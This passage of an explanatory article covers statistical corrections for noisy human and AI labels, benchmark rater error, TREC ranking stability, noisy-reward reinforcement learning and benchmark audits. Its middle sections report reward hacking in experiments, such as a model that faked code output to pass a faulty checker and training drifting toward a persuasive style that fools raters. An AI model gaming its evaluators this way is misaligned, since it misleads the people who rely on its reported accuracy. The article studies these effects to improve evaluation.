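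Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 uses only the experts' labels. The best value in between depends on how closely the raters' labels follow the experts'. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), which applies the method to model evaluation, notes that any fixed λ gives an unbiased estimate, even if the cheap labels are biased.

The table compares the methods for a model with a true accuracy of 60%, using the variance formulas in Chen, Lu and colleagues' *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026). In this example, *a* = 0.2, *r* = 0.1, the experts are always right, both groups judge the same 200 solutions, and only the raters judge another 1,000.

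| Method | Average result | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' score, uncorrected | 62% | ±3.0 points |
| Experts' labels alone | 60% | ±6.8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 60% | ±8.0 points |
| PPI | 60% | ±6.0 points |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 60% | ±5.2 points |

The Rogan–Gladen correction gives a wider margin of error here than using the 200 expert labels alone. Even an unlimited number of ratings from non-experts would only reduce the margin to ±6.8 points, the same as with the expert labels alone. According to Lee and colleagues' formula, if half of the solutions are correct and *a* and *r* are equal, both must be below about 15% for the correction to beat the expert labels alone. None of the seven AI judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for this, though GPT-4.1-mini was on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

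PPI++ makes better use of the same labels, reaching ±5.2 points. Without the cheap ratings, experts would have to judge about 340 solutions to get the same precision, which is about 140 more. At 90 minutes per solution, the time grading took in *Hard2Verify*, the cheap ratings save over 200 hours of expert work.

Chen and colleagues proved that PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. In small samples, even PPI++ can do worse than the expert labels alone, because organisers have to estimate λ from the same few labels. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *No Free Lunch* that PPI++ helps only if the cheap and expert labels correlate strongly enough. For normally distributed data with *n* expert labels, the correlation has to be at least 1/√(*n* − 2), which is 0.33 for 11 labels and 0.07 for 200. In the example above, it is about 0.7. Organisers can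 work out how many expert labels to buy with the formulas in Poulet and colleagues' *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026).

PPI also requires the expert sample to resemble the rest of the solutions. Suppose the experts labelled an older set in which 75% of solutions were correct. With the same error rates, raters would accept 72.5% of that set, so they would seem 2.5 points too strict. PPI would raise the score of 62% to 64.5%, although the true accuracy is 60%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 60% because it uses only *a* and *r*, which are the same in both sets, and Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason.

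But an older set may also be easier or come from a different model, in which case *a* and *r* have probably changed. It is safer to draw the expert sample at random from the campaign's solutions, separately for each model, and use PPI++.

### The corrections on real data

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tried these methods on two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using their answers to questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The true accuracies were known, and AI models judged the answers. The table gives Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points when the judge was Mistral Large, with 95% intervals in brackets.

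| | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate expert labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

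In biology, the judge scored the better model almost 13 points lower than the other, and the shared correction widened that gap to 33 points. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so it could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Dividing by a J that small multiplies any error about tenfold, which also explains the very wide interval for the correction with separate error rates. PPI++ ranked the two models correctly but overestimated the difference between them, and its interval doesn't contain the true value.

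The mathematics result is more worrying in one respect, because the judge's J was moderate for both models and the difference between the two values could have been chance, yet the shared correction turned a practical tie into a clear win for Qwen. When the models are close, checking that the error rates look similar is therefore not enough.

Fiedler recommends publishing both error rates and J for each model, with intervals, and making a weaker claim when J is low instead of looking for a method that gives a better result. The same advice applies to human raters. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, raters were wrong more than 40% of the time even before training, so their J can't have been much above 0.2. No correction would have made a benchmark built on their labels reliable.

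### Legibility and the mix of solutions

A legibility study measures rater accuracy for its own sake, but the usual figure also depends on how many of the solutions are correct. If that share is *s*, rater accuracy is

*s*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *s*)(1 − *a*).

Raters who easily recognise correct solutions but struggle to catch wrong ones might have *r* = 0.1 and *a* = 0.4. The last column shows a rater who clicks "correct" every time without reading.

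| Correct solutions in the set | Rater accuracy | Always clicking "correct" |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 66% | 20% |
| 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 80% | 84% | 80% |

The raters and their error rates are identical in all three rows. Suppose a researcher samples solutions from two models, one right 50% of the time and the other 80%, without balancing correct and incorrect ones. The researcher could mistakenly conclude that the stronger model writes more legibly, although it is only right more often. Kirchner and colleagues avoided this in their main campaign by giving each rater a balance of correct and incorrect solutions from every model.

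When a balanced set isn't possible, balanced accuracy solves the same problem. It is the average of 1 − *a* and 1 − *r*, which is 75% in every row. Collot and colleagues recommend it for choosing judges, because selecting on ordinary accuracy can favour a judge that distorts the pass rates.

Even balanced accuracy doesn't show which mistakes raters make. Raters with *a* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.4 also have a balanced accuracy of 75%. Given 100 solutions, 80 correct, the first group would accept 80, of which 8 are wrong. The second group would accept 50, of which 2 are wrong, and reject 32 correct ones. Someone checking code before it controls a machine would probably prefer the second result, while someone looking for ideas might prefer the first.

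The two rates also call for different remedies. Clearer writing could help if *r* is high, because the solutions may be correct but hard to follow. If *a* is high, raters are finding the mistakes convincing, and clearer writing might make them more so. Accuracy alone can hide a change in either rate, as with the plain and polished solutions, so a legibility study should report both rates.

### When the reference label is wrong

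So far, we have assumed that the reference labels are perfect. Suppose instead that 5% are wrong, about the error rate that Dekoninck and colleagues estimated for a single judge of proofs. A rater who judges 90% of solutions correctly is marked correct when the rater's label and the reference label are both right or both wrong. If the errors are independent, measured accuracy is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86%.

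More accurate raters lose more of their score. A perfect rater would score 95%, a rater with a true accuracy of 75% would score 72.5%, and a guesser would still score 50%. Measured differences in accuracy between models shrink by a tenth.

If raters' errors and errors in the reference labels aren't independent, measured accuracy can be higher or lower than true accuracy. The expert who made a reference label may have missed the same subtle gap as the raters. If 5% of the reference labels are wrong and the raters' true accuracy is 90%, their measured accuracy is 95% when every wrong label matches a rater's mistake and 85% when none does.

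Reference errors most distort the measured false acceptance rate of a strong model. If 900 of 1,000 solutions are correct and 5% of the reference labels are wrong, 140 solutions are labelled incorrect, of which 95 are incorrect and 45 are correct. With a true false acceptance rate of *a* = 0.2 and a false rejection rate of *r* = 0.1, raters accept 19 of the 95 and, rightly, about 40 of the 45. The measured false acceptance rate is therefore about 42%, more than twice the true rate, while the false rejection rate hardly changes.

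Before concluding that a strong model's mistakes are unusually deceptive, researchers should recheck the reference label of every "incorrect" solution that raters accepted. In this example there are only about 60 such solutions, and most of them are correct.

Neither correction solves this problem. Lee and colleagues assume that human evaluation is the ground truth and that an agreed procedure has settled any disagreements. PPI likewise estimates the share of solutions that the experts would accept, so if the experts accept too many, the estimate is too high.

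### Many ratings from one person

The margins of error above assume that every rating is independent. Ratings from the same person aren't, because raters differ in skill and strictness.

In Kirchner and colleagues' main campaign, 75 raters made 15,983 judgements. If the average accuracy was 75% and every judgement was independent, the standard error would be 0.34 percentage points. If the raters' own accuracies varied around 75% with a standard deviation of 6 points, the standard error would rise to about 0.8 points, because the judgements came from only 75 people. With ten raters, as in the pilot, it could not fall below 1.9 points, however many solutions they judged.

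The simplest remedy is a cluster bootstrap. The analyst draws 75 raters at random from the 75, allowing repeats, takes all the judgements of each rater drawn, and recalculates the result. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. If strict or careless raters strongly influence the figure, the results will vary a lot between draws.

Kim and colleagues, whose 45 scientists assessed peer reviews, combined such a bootstrap with the Rogan–Gladen correction to estimate how often two reviewers of a paper raised similar criticisms. They used an AI classifier to compare 65,704 pairs. In a test, the classifier had recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. In each of 10,000 repetitions, the researchers drew 82 papers with replacement, recalculated the share of pairs classified as similar, drew new error rates consistent with the test,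 and applied the correction. The resulting interval allows for differences between papers and uncertainty about the classifier's error rates, but it assumes that those rates are the same for all pairs.

A campaign can follow the same steps with raters instead of papers. If raters also judge several solutions to the same problem, the ratings for each problem form a cluster too, because an unusually tricky problem can mislead every rater.

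If every rater judges both models in a comparison, most of the effect of a rater's strictness cancels in the difference between the models' scores. The bootstrap should then keep each rater's judgements of the two models together. Fiedler gives similar advice for questions that both models answered.

The effect cancels completely only if raters are equally strict with both models. In the summaries that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalysed, the same rater's estimated severity varied between sources. Many of those estimates came from small samples, so some of the variation may be noise. But a rater who dislikes one model's style could also produce this pattern, and bootstrapping raters would at least include that variation in the interval.

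### Why search rankings survived disagreement

Researchers who compare search engines have long worked with unreliable labels. Since the 1990s, TREC, a series of workshops run by the US standards agency NIST, has had human assessors judge whether the documents that competing systems retrieve are relevant. Assessors often disagree, but Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, found that the systems' ranking stayed almost the same when different sets of judgements were used.

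In *Evaluating the Evaluation* (2003), Voorhees repeated the test with short answers to 500 factual questions, which are closer to model solutions. Three assessors independently labelled 15,948 answers as right, wrong, inexact or unsupported by the document cited. They disagreed on 1,886 (12%). But most answers were obviously wrong, and the assessors disagreed on half of the 3,725 that at least one of them did not call wrong. For example, when the question was who Tom Cruise was married to, some accepted "Kidman" and others wanted "Nicole Kidman".

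Voorhees ranked the systems separately with each assessor's labels and compared these rankings with the official one, which came from adjudicated labels. The comparison used Kendall's τ, the share of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for random ones. When systems were scored by their number of right answers, τ averaged 0.945, so on average fewer than 3% of the pairs changed order.

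For the official score, which also rewarded systems for identifying which of their answers were reliable, τ was slightly lower at 0.930. Only 4 of the 177 swaps in ranking were between systems at least 0.05 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, and none were between systems at least 0.07 apart. Voorhees calculated that 0.07 was also the smallest gap that a different set of 500 questions would reverse less than 5% of the time. Changing the assessor therefore reordered only systems that a different set of questions could also have reordered.

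This was possible because the assessors' errors affected all the systems in much the same way. For document searches, TREC pools the documents that different systems retrieve, removes duplicates and sorts the rest by reference number. An assessor judges each document once, and that judgement counts for every system that retrieved it, so a strict assessor lowers all the scores together.

The formula for reported accuracy shows why systems keep the same order. Lenient assessors with *a* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.1 would score systems with true accuracies of 60% and 70% at 62% and 69%. Strict assessors with *a* = 0.05 and *r* = 0.3 would score them at 44% and 50.5%. Both scores fall by about 18 points, but the better system stays ahead. In the lecture slides *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, Voorhees warns that absolute scores are not meaningful, and that a small, fair set of judgements is always preferable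 to a larger one that may be biased.

Systematic errors can change rankings much more. *The Effect of Assessor Errors on IR System Evaluation* (Carterette and Soboroff, 2010) found that when some assessors in a TREC track with many topics made significant, systematic errors, average scores changed little but system rankings could change a lot. For example, an assessor might accept any document containing the search terms, which would favour systems that look for exactly those words.

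*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) compared search systems built on language models with artificial rankings of controlled quality. Human judgements placed the selected artificial rankings above all the language-model systems, while AI judges placed them below all of those systems. A correlation calculated over all systems can hide such errors because it includes many easy comparisons between good and bad systems. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) cites an experiment in which the rank correlation between AI and human judgements (Kendall's τ) fell to around 0.51 among the 20 best systems, which means that they ordered about a quarter of the pairs of systems differently.

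Campaigns that rate model solutions meet TREC's condition only in part. If raters judge just the final answer, two models that both answer $75 can share a verdict. But if raters judge the reasoning, each solution is a new text with its own style and mistakes, and raters may accept one model's mistakes more readily than another's. Developers also tend to compare closely matched models, and a small difference in *a* is enough to change their order. Researchers can't use TREC's stable rankings to justify a campaign's ranking unless they have estimated the error rates separately for each model.

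## How wrong labels act in training

Training also depends on comparisons, but between solutions by the same model. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model produces a group of solutions to each problem, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Wrong labels do a lot of harm if they stop the better kinds of solution from scoring higher, and limited harm otherwise.

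### Why random errors mostly cost time

If a share *p* of the solutions of one type, such as those in a plain style, are correct, that type earns an average reward of *a* + (1 − *a* − *r*)*p*, the same formula as for reported accuracy. With *a* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.1, a type that is right 80% of the time earns 0.76, and one that is right 60% of the time earns 0.62. The wrong labels reduce the gap between them from 0.20 to 0.14, which slows learning. As with benchmark scores, the type that is right more often still earns more if *a* + *r* is below 1 and both rates are the same for every type.

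A reward model, which predicts how likely raters are to accept a solution, can even remove random errors. If it could fully recognise what separates correct from incorrect solutions, it would learn from these raters to score correct ones 0.9 and incorrect ones 0.2. A cut-off at 0.5 would then sort every solution correctly, even if 15% of the training labels were wrong. Real reward models recognise the difference less reliably, but random errors on similar solutions do partly cancel out.

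Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived how the share of incorrect solutions, *w*, changes during this kind of training:

d*w*/d*t* = −η *J* *w*²(1 − *w*)² / σ.

Here η is the learning rate, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and *J* is again 1 − *a* − *r*. Since η, σ and the terms in *w* are all positive, incorrect solutions die out if *J* is above zero and take over if it is below zero. Apart from this, noise only affects the speed, especially when few incorrect solutions remain. Their share then shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*² if raters never reject correct solutions, but only in proportion to 1/*t* if they do. Cutting the remaining share to a hundredth requires training for 10 times as long in the first case and 100 times as long in the second. In experiments with a small model on Python tasks, accuracy rose when *J* was positive and fell when it was negative,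 as the theory predicts.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tested how random errors affect training on short programming exercises. They trained Qwen3 8B with unit tests as the reward, but reversed all the results for a random share of the groups. When they reversed up to 20% of the groups, the final score was within 1 percentage point of the score without noise. At 30% it was about 2 points lower, and at 40% and above it dropped substantially. The 95% interval at 20% includes a loss of up to 2.9 points. That interval reflects only the variation between training runs, all scored on the same 90 validation problems, and not how the results might differ on new problems.

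Reversing a whole group is a mild kind of error. If it happens with probability 0.2, the average training signal is 0.8 − 0.2 = 60% as strong as it should be, but it still points in the right direction. Human raters are more likely to misjudge single solutions, which scrambles the ranking within a group. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the results for 10% of individual solutions, the final score was 86.3%, compared with 88.3% when they reversed whole groups and 88.4% without noise. They ran the single-solution version only twice, so the difference is uncertain, but 86.3% is probably the better guide to the effect of careless rating.

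### When a convincing style earns more

Suppose the model can write in two styles. Its plain solutions are correct 80% of the time, and raters accept 10% of the wrong ones (*a* = 0.1) and reject 10% of the correct ones (*r* = 0.1). Its polished solutions are correct 60% of the time, but raters accept 60% of the wrong ones (*a* = 0.6) and reject 5% of the correct ones (*r* = 0.05). Plain solutions receive an average reward of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and polished ones receive 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.81. Training therefore moves the model towards the polished style.

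| Polished solutions | Average reward | True accuracy | Overall *a* | Overall *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.75 | 78% | 19% | 10% |
| 50% | 0.78 | 70% | 43% | 8% |
| 100% | 0.81 | 60% | 60% | 5% |

In the first row, the overall error rates are almost the same as in the example with random errors. *J* is about 0.71, so someone who measured it before training would expect learning to be slower but sound. *J* is also positive for each style (0.8 and 0.35), and it stays positive throughout. But the theory behind the sign of *J* assumes that all solutions have the same error rates, and here the rates differ between the styles. The raters' overall false acceptance rate triples during training, although they judge each style as before.

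Training favours the polished style once raters accept more than 42.5% of its wrong solutions. Raters exceeded that rate in Wen and colleagues' reading task, where they accepted 65% to 70% of the trained models' wrong answers.

### Why the experiments disagree

The harm from wrong labels varies widely across recent experiments. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found large losses, while Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found almost none from unit tests that accept wrong programs. The table compares these two studies with two others.

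| Study | Model | Fault in the labels | Effect on final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | All results reversed for 20% of groups | Less than 1 point lower |
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | A 4B model judges the programs instead of tests | 23 points lower |
| Egashira and colleagues | OLMo3-7B, Qwen3-1.7B | Moderate random errors | Similar, but reached later |
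| Egashira and colleagues | OLMo3-7B, Qwen3-1.7B | Any solution containing "python" accepted | Near zero |
| Zhu and Kang | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Wrong answer key for 10% to 100% of problems | 1.5 to 9.8 points lower |
| Zhu and Kang | Five models, 32B to 685B | Human errors in 62% of 600 database queries | 5.7 to 12.1 points lower |
| Zhang | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | Weak tests that always accept the same wrong programs | 0.2 points lower |

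A wrong answer key does more harm than random errors, which differ from one attempt to the next and partly cancel. If the key to the paint problem listed $100 instead of $75, the checker would reject every correct solution and accept every solution that rounds up to four gallons. On this problem *r* would be 1, so *J* would equal −*a* and training would push the model towards the mistake each time the problem came up.

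The wrong answer keys in Zhu and Kang's mathematics experiment were mistakes the untrained model had made, so it already tended to give those answers. It earned on average 149% more reward from the wrong keys than from the right ones. When trained with only wrong keys, it reached about the same final accuracy as when it was rewarded just for putting its answer in a box.

An earlier experiment used the same kind of wrong keys and came within 5% of the accuracy from clean data. Zhu and Kang rechecked its keys and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right, because the problem had several valid answers or the answer was in an unusual form. This explains part of the disagreement between studies, and the kind of noise explains more of it, since other studies that found models robust had reversed rewards at random.

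Weak tests, by contrast, usually accept the right programs too. In Zhang's experiment, one copy of the model learned from about three tests per task and another from roughly a hundred different ones. The weak tests inflated the reward by 8.4 points, but the two copies performed almost equally on new tasks, with a statistical upper limit of 0.75 points on the difference. The untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs, and their share didn't grow during training. The 55 wrong programs in the largest category were all different, so there was probably no general trick to learn. Also, only about 48% of the 2,821 accepted programs that failed the stronger tests were actually wrong. The models were small and training lasted only 400 steps, so a larger model might still learn to exploit weak tests.

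Egashira and colleagues trained a model using a checker that accepted any solution to an arithmetic problem if it contained a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it at the start of mostly correct solutions, and accuracy stopped improving before it reached the level achieved without the faulty rule. When the word was "python", the model wrote code that nobody ran and made up the output, and accuracy collapsed. The damage therefore depended on whether the model could still solve the problem while following the habit that came with the word.

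The checker's initial error rate predicted the model's final accuracy poorly. When the checker accepted nearby answers only above or only below the correct one, it made fewer errors at the start than when it accepted both, but final accuracy was worse, apparently because the model learned to overestimate or underestimate.

False rejections were easier for the model to avoid. One checker rejected every correct answer in English, so *r* began close to 1, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. Human raters might similarly reject solutions in an unfamiliar notation. The model can change its notation, but it can't avoid false rejections if the raters reject every solution on a topic.

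A weak judge may combine several of these faults. In the run by Plesner and colleagues, the 4B judge accepted over 90% of correct test results, but it also accepted too many wrong ones. Accuracy peaked early and then fell while the judge's scores kept rising. This matches the example with polished solutions, though we can't tell from one run what the model was exploiting.

The errors people make on persuasive solutions probably resemble those caused by trigger words more than those caused by weak tests. A confident tone or complicated code can mislead raters on many problems, so a model that discovers either one can use it again. Ordinary slips by tired raters are closer to the random errors that training tolerates.

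### Step labels and PRM800K

A developer can make it harder for a model to get rewarded for a convincing style by rewarding each step instead of the whole solution. This requires step labels, which researchers first collected from people on a small scale. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), annotators saw a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. Every step before that one counted as correct, and the rest as incorrect. Two annotators labelled each solution in a 20% subset. The researchers removed the work of annotators who often disagreed with others, along with problems that annotators had flagged as ambiguous. This removed about a fifth of the data and left 9,856 step labels.

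PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2023, was about 80 times larger. It contains 800,000 labels for the steps of models' solutions to competition-style mathematics problems. In its second phase, the researchers divided the work into rounds, called generations, and used their best reward model so far to choose the next solutions to label, especially those it rated highly but that had a wrong final answer. In each round, every labeller also judged a reserved set of solutions for which the researchers had their own labels.

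The resulting reward model was clearly better than one trained only on whether the final answer was right. Using it to choose among many solutions to each problem gave correct answers to 78% of the problems in a sample of the MATH test set. These models are long out of date, but other researchers have continued to train models on the labels.

Those labels contain errors despite the checks. *VersaPRM* (2025) puts their accuracy at around 80%, citing only a discussion on the dataset's GitHub page. It gives the figure while discussing how many whole solutions have correct labels. If 80% of ten-step solutions have no label errors, then about 98% of the step labels are right. But if the 80% refers to steps, only about 11% of ten-step solutions have no label errors.

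### Filtering doubtful labels

The easiest remedy is to discard labels that look unreliable. *Athena* (2025) tested this on automatic step labels. These are usually made by having a model continue the solution several times from a given step and counting how many continuations reach the known answer, as *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) describes. The resulting label can be wrong, because a continuation may repair a faulty step or go wrong after a sound one. *Athena* used a weak and a strong model for the continuations and kept only the steps on which their labels agreed. On 50 problems from PRM800K, the two models' labels were 78.2% and 83.4% accurate on their own, and 94.1% accurate where they agreed.

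This is almost what independent errors would produce. Two such labellers would both be right on 65.2% of steps and both be wrong on 3.6%, so the labels they agree on would be 94.7% accurate. The filter would also discard about 31% of the steps, presumably including many of the hard ones. If both labellers always missed the same flaw, the filter would keep all of those errors.

Filtering labels to raise accuracy may not be worth the lost data if it leaves the reward model few hard steps to train on. For human labels, filtering makes most sense when timing logs or hidden items suggest that raters were careless. It removes few of the errors caused by persuasive solutions, because raters tend to agree on them.

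### Relabelling and better checks

The most direct evidence supports correcting the labels. Zhu and Kang took 600 tasks in which a model has to turn a question into a database query, and corrected 372 of the reference queries. One author proposed each correction, a second checked it, and another settled disagreements. All five models did better when trained on the corrected set than on the original.

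Correcting every label is rarely affordable, but some labels matter much more than others. In the example with two styles, experts could recheck only the polished solutions that raters had accepted. Catching three in ten of the wrong ones would be enough to lower *a* from 0.6 to 0.42, and the plain style would then earn slightly more than the polished one. The PRM800K researchers directed their labellers similarly and found that this made the labels significantly more useful for training.

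Accurate checks during training can also help. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. When the faults had only made accuracy level off, using the perfect checker for one step in ten mostly restored normal progress. The model kept using the trick that got answers past the faulty checker, but combined it with correct reasoning. The faulty checker therefore accepted nearly everything, and the model learned only from the steps with the perfect checker. When the faults had caused a collapse, one step in ten only delayed it, and preventing it required the perfect checker at every second step.

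Developers can also change the training method to allow for noise, but there is little evidence that this helps. Zhu and Kang tried five such methods with half of the answer keys wrong. All five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary training on clean data, and none was consistently better than ordinary training on the same noisy data. They gave one method the true noise rates, which a developer wouldn't normally know.

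The example with two styles suggests that even knowing the error rates may not be enough. Correcting with a single pair of error rates works like a shared correction of benchmark scores. It can restore the strength of a signal that random errors have weakened, but it would only widen the polished style's lead.

Replacing human labels with tests or formal proofs removes the influence of style, since a confident tone has no effect on a proof checker. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* uses formal checks to label steps for a reward model, but this only works for steps that can be translated into a formal language. Better tests also don't always produce a better model. In Zhang's experiment, better tests removed the inflated reward but barely improved what the small models could do.

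Language models can replace human labellers, but they also need clear instructions. In *VersaPRM*, a model labelled reasoning steps using written definitions and the known answer. Among solutions it had labelled entirely correct, its labels matched the researchers' judgement 83% of the time. Without the definitions and the answer, agreement fell to 7%.

### Why the same raters can't reveal the error

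Developers usually keep some labelled solutions out of training and test the reward model on them. This shows whether the model has merely memorised its training examples. But if the same raters labelled the test solutions, the test can't show whether those raters all miss the same kinds of mistake.

In the polished style, 27% of the raters' labels are wrong (24% are false acceptances and 3% are false rejections). A reward model that copied the raters exactly would score 100% on a test set of polished solutions that they had labelled. A model that judged every solution correctly would score 73%, so a developer who used this test to choose between the two would pick the worse one. The trained model's reported accuracy would also rise from 75% to 81%, while its true accuracy fell from 78% to 60%. Having the same raters label more solutions would make these misleading figures more precise without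 correcting them.

The same limitation applies to good human data. Dekoninck and colleagues trained an 8B model on their proof labels, and it reached 88.1% accuracy at judging proofs. If the judges consistently missed a certain kind of gap, the model could have learned to miss it too without lowering its score.

Image recognition had this problem on a large scale. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* (2021) examined ten widely used test sets and found that an average of 3.4% of the labels were wrong, according to VentureBeat's *MIT study finds systematic labeling errors in popular AI benchmark datasets*. Larger models reproduced more of the labelling errors, so they looked better than they were. With corrected labels, a smaller model could outperform a larger one if mislabelled images made up a somewhat larger share of the test.

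The test labels therefore need to come from a different source. In *Knowing Before Saying* (2025), Afzal, Matthes and colleagues trained a program to predict whether a model's solution would be right. GPT-4o mini labelled the training solutions, but for one of the two models, paid students labelled the test solutions. The students agreed with GPT-4o mini on 90.9% to 94.8% of these, depending on the dataset. For the other model, GPT-4o mini labelled the test solutions too, and the researchers advise caution about those results. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), people rechecked 450 automatic step labels that the researchers had kept out of training, and corrected 46.

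A different source of labels helps only if it doesn't make the same mistakes, so a second group of crowd workers with the same time limit may add little. Experts with enough time are a better choice, and they may not need to label many solutions. In the example, if they judged 100 solutions from before training and 100 from after, they would find a fall of about 18 points, with a margin of error of about 13.

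## Auditing, repairing and reporting a finished campaign

Having experts judge a few hundred solutions again can expose errors that all the original raters shared. A full audit also checks the data files, the sampling and the published figures. Recent audits of well-known benchmarks found serious faults even where several qualified people had reviewed every item. Organisers should decide beforehand how the audit will work, because it is tempting to stop looking for errors once the result has improved.

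### Tracing the figures back to the ratings

To start the audit, someone who did not write the original analysis can recalculate a published figure from the raw ratings and account for every rating missing from the final data. They then check a few dozen ratings to confirm that the rater saw the right problem, that the solution came from the named model, and that the reference label belongs to that problem.

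The auditor also needs to know which version of the instructions each rater followed. Otherwise, a label that followed an older rule looks like a careless one. Peng, Saeeda and colleagues (2025), in *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)*, propose a card that records who owns the guidelines, how versions are numbered and how changes reach the annotators. They designed it for images used in driving systems, but a rating campaign could use the same fields.

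Simple mistakes in the files and figures seem to be common. Thomson, Reiter and Belz (2024), in *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP*, describe a project in which 20 laboratories repeat published experiments where people judged computer-written text. They selected the first six experiments systematically from papers published between 2018 and 2022, and found at least one flaw in each.

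| Kind of flaw | Experiments affected (of six) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in code | 2 | The analysis counted only the last error in each sentence |
| A confusing response form | 1 | Participants typed a list of scores, one per sentence, and left some out |
| Inappropriate exclusions | 3 | Researchers removed people whose answers seemed too far from what they expected |
| Misreported numbers | 2 | A paper reported 50 items for each of two conditions, but there were 25 |
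| A breach of research ethics | 1 | The published data included crowd workers' identifiers |

In the faulty count example, annotators had marked four factual errors in three sentences. The code stored one entry per sentence, so the second error in a sentence overwrote the first and the total came to three. In a campaign with several raters per solution, the same bug would keep only the last rater's label for each solution.

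Another script loaded one system's texts twice and never loaded those of a second system. The researchers said the mistake was not in the original experiment and appeared when they documented their code, but anyone who repeated the study with the published script would have compared the wrong systems. A one-line test that all the compared texts are different would have caught the mistake.

Thomson and colleagues also describe a seventh experiment, in which the researchers dropped any score too far from the median of the four scores. In a simplified example, this rule reduces the scores 1, 1, 2 and 0 to 1 and 1. Agreement then looks perfect because the scores from the two annotators who disagreed have been removed. The usual version of the rule allows three times the distance from the median and would have kept all four.

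Six experiments are a small sample, and some of these flaws may have had little effect on the conclusions. But only 13% of the researchers whom the project contacted were willing and able to supply what was needed to repeat their experiments, and there is little reason to think that the rest made fewer mistakes. Thomson and colleagues cite Carlisle's study of medical trials submitted to one journal, which found flaws in 44% of the trials for which he had data on individual patients and in 2% of the others.

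Most of the remedies take little effort. A second researcher can read the code, or write a separate version and compare the results. Menus are safer than typed lists. A pilot can test the instructions and every step from the rater's click to the final table.

### Random items as well as suspicious ones

Once the files are in order, experts judge some of the solutions again. The obvious candidates are solutions on which raters disagreed, solutions that a rater judged in an implausibly short time, and solutions where a strong model's verdict differs from the label. Checking these is an efficient way to find errors, but the error rate among them is a misleading estimate of the rate in the whole campaign.

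Suppose a campaign has 1,000 labels and 100 look suspicious. Experts recheck all 100 and find 50 wrong. They also recheck a random 200 of the other 900 and find 8 wrong, or 4%, which implies about 36 wrong labels among the 900. The estimate for the whole campaign is therefore 86 wrong labels, or 8.6%, give or take about 2 points. Using only the suspicious labels would have given an estimate of 50%, and pooling all 300 rechecked labels would have given 19%.

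Each task in SWE-bench Verified asks a model to fix a reported problem in an open-source Python project, and hidden tests decide whether the fix works. To create the benchmark in 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark, and kept 500. According to *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI later audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported. OpenAI found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

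In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow and rejected working fixes that differed in some detail from the original. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, although the task description never mentioned that name. In another 26, the tests were too wide. For example, one set covered three separate problems, but the description explained only one. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

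The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a good model had trouble with, which are the tasks most likely to have faulty tests. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the full 500, a figure best read as a minimum because nobody audited the other 362. Since o3 solved those consistently, few of them can have tests that reject nearly every correct fix. But some may have tests that accept incomplete fixes, which can't be found by checking only a model's failures.

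Surprisingly many flawed tasks got past three engineers. Even if all 1,199 tasks that OpenAI discarded in 2024 were flawed, the reviewers let through at least 82 of 1,281 flawed tasks, or 6%. This may be partly because a reviewer who sees only the description and the tests has to imagine all the correct fixes that the tests might reject, whereas by 2026 the auditors could look at what a capable model had tried.

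### A ceiling that models can pass

If no model could solve the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best reported score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. Progress had slowed, and it looked as if models were running out of tasks they could solve.

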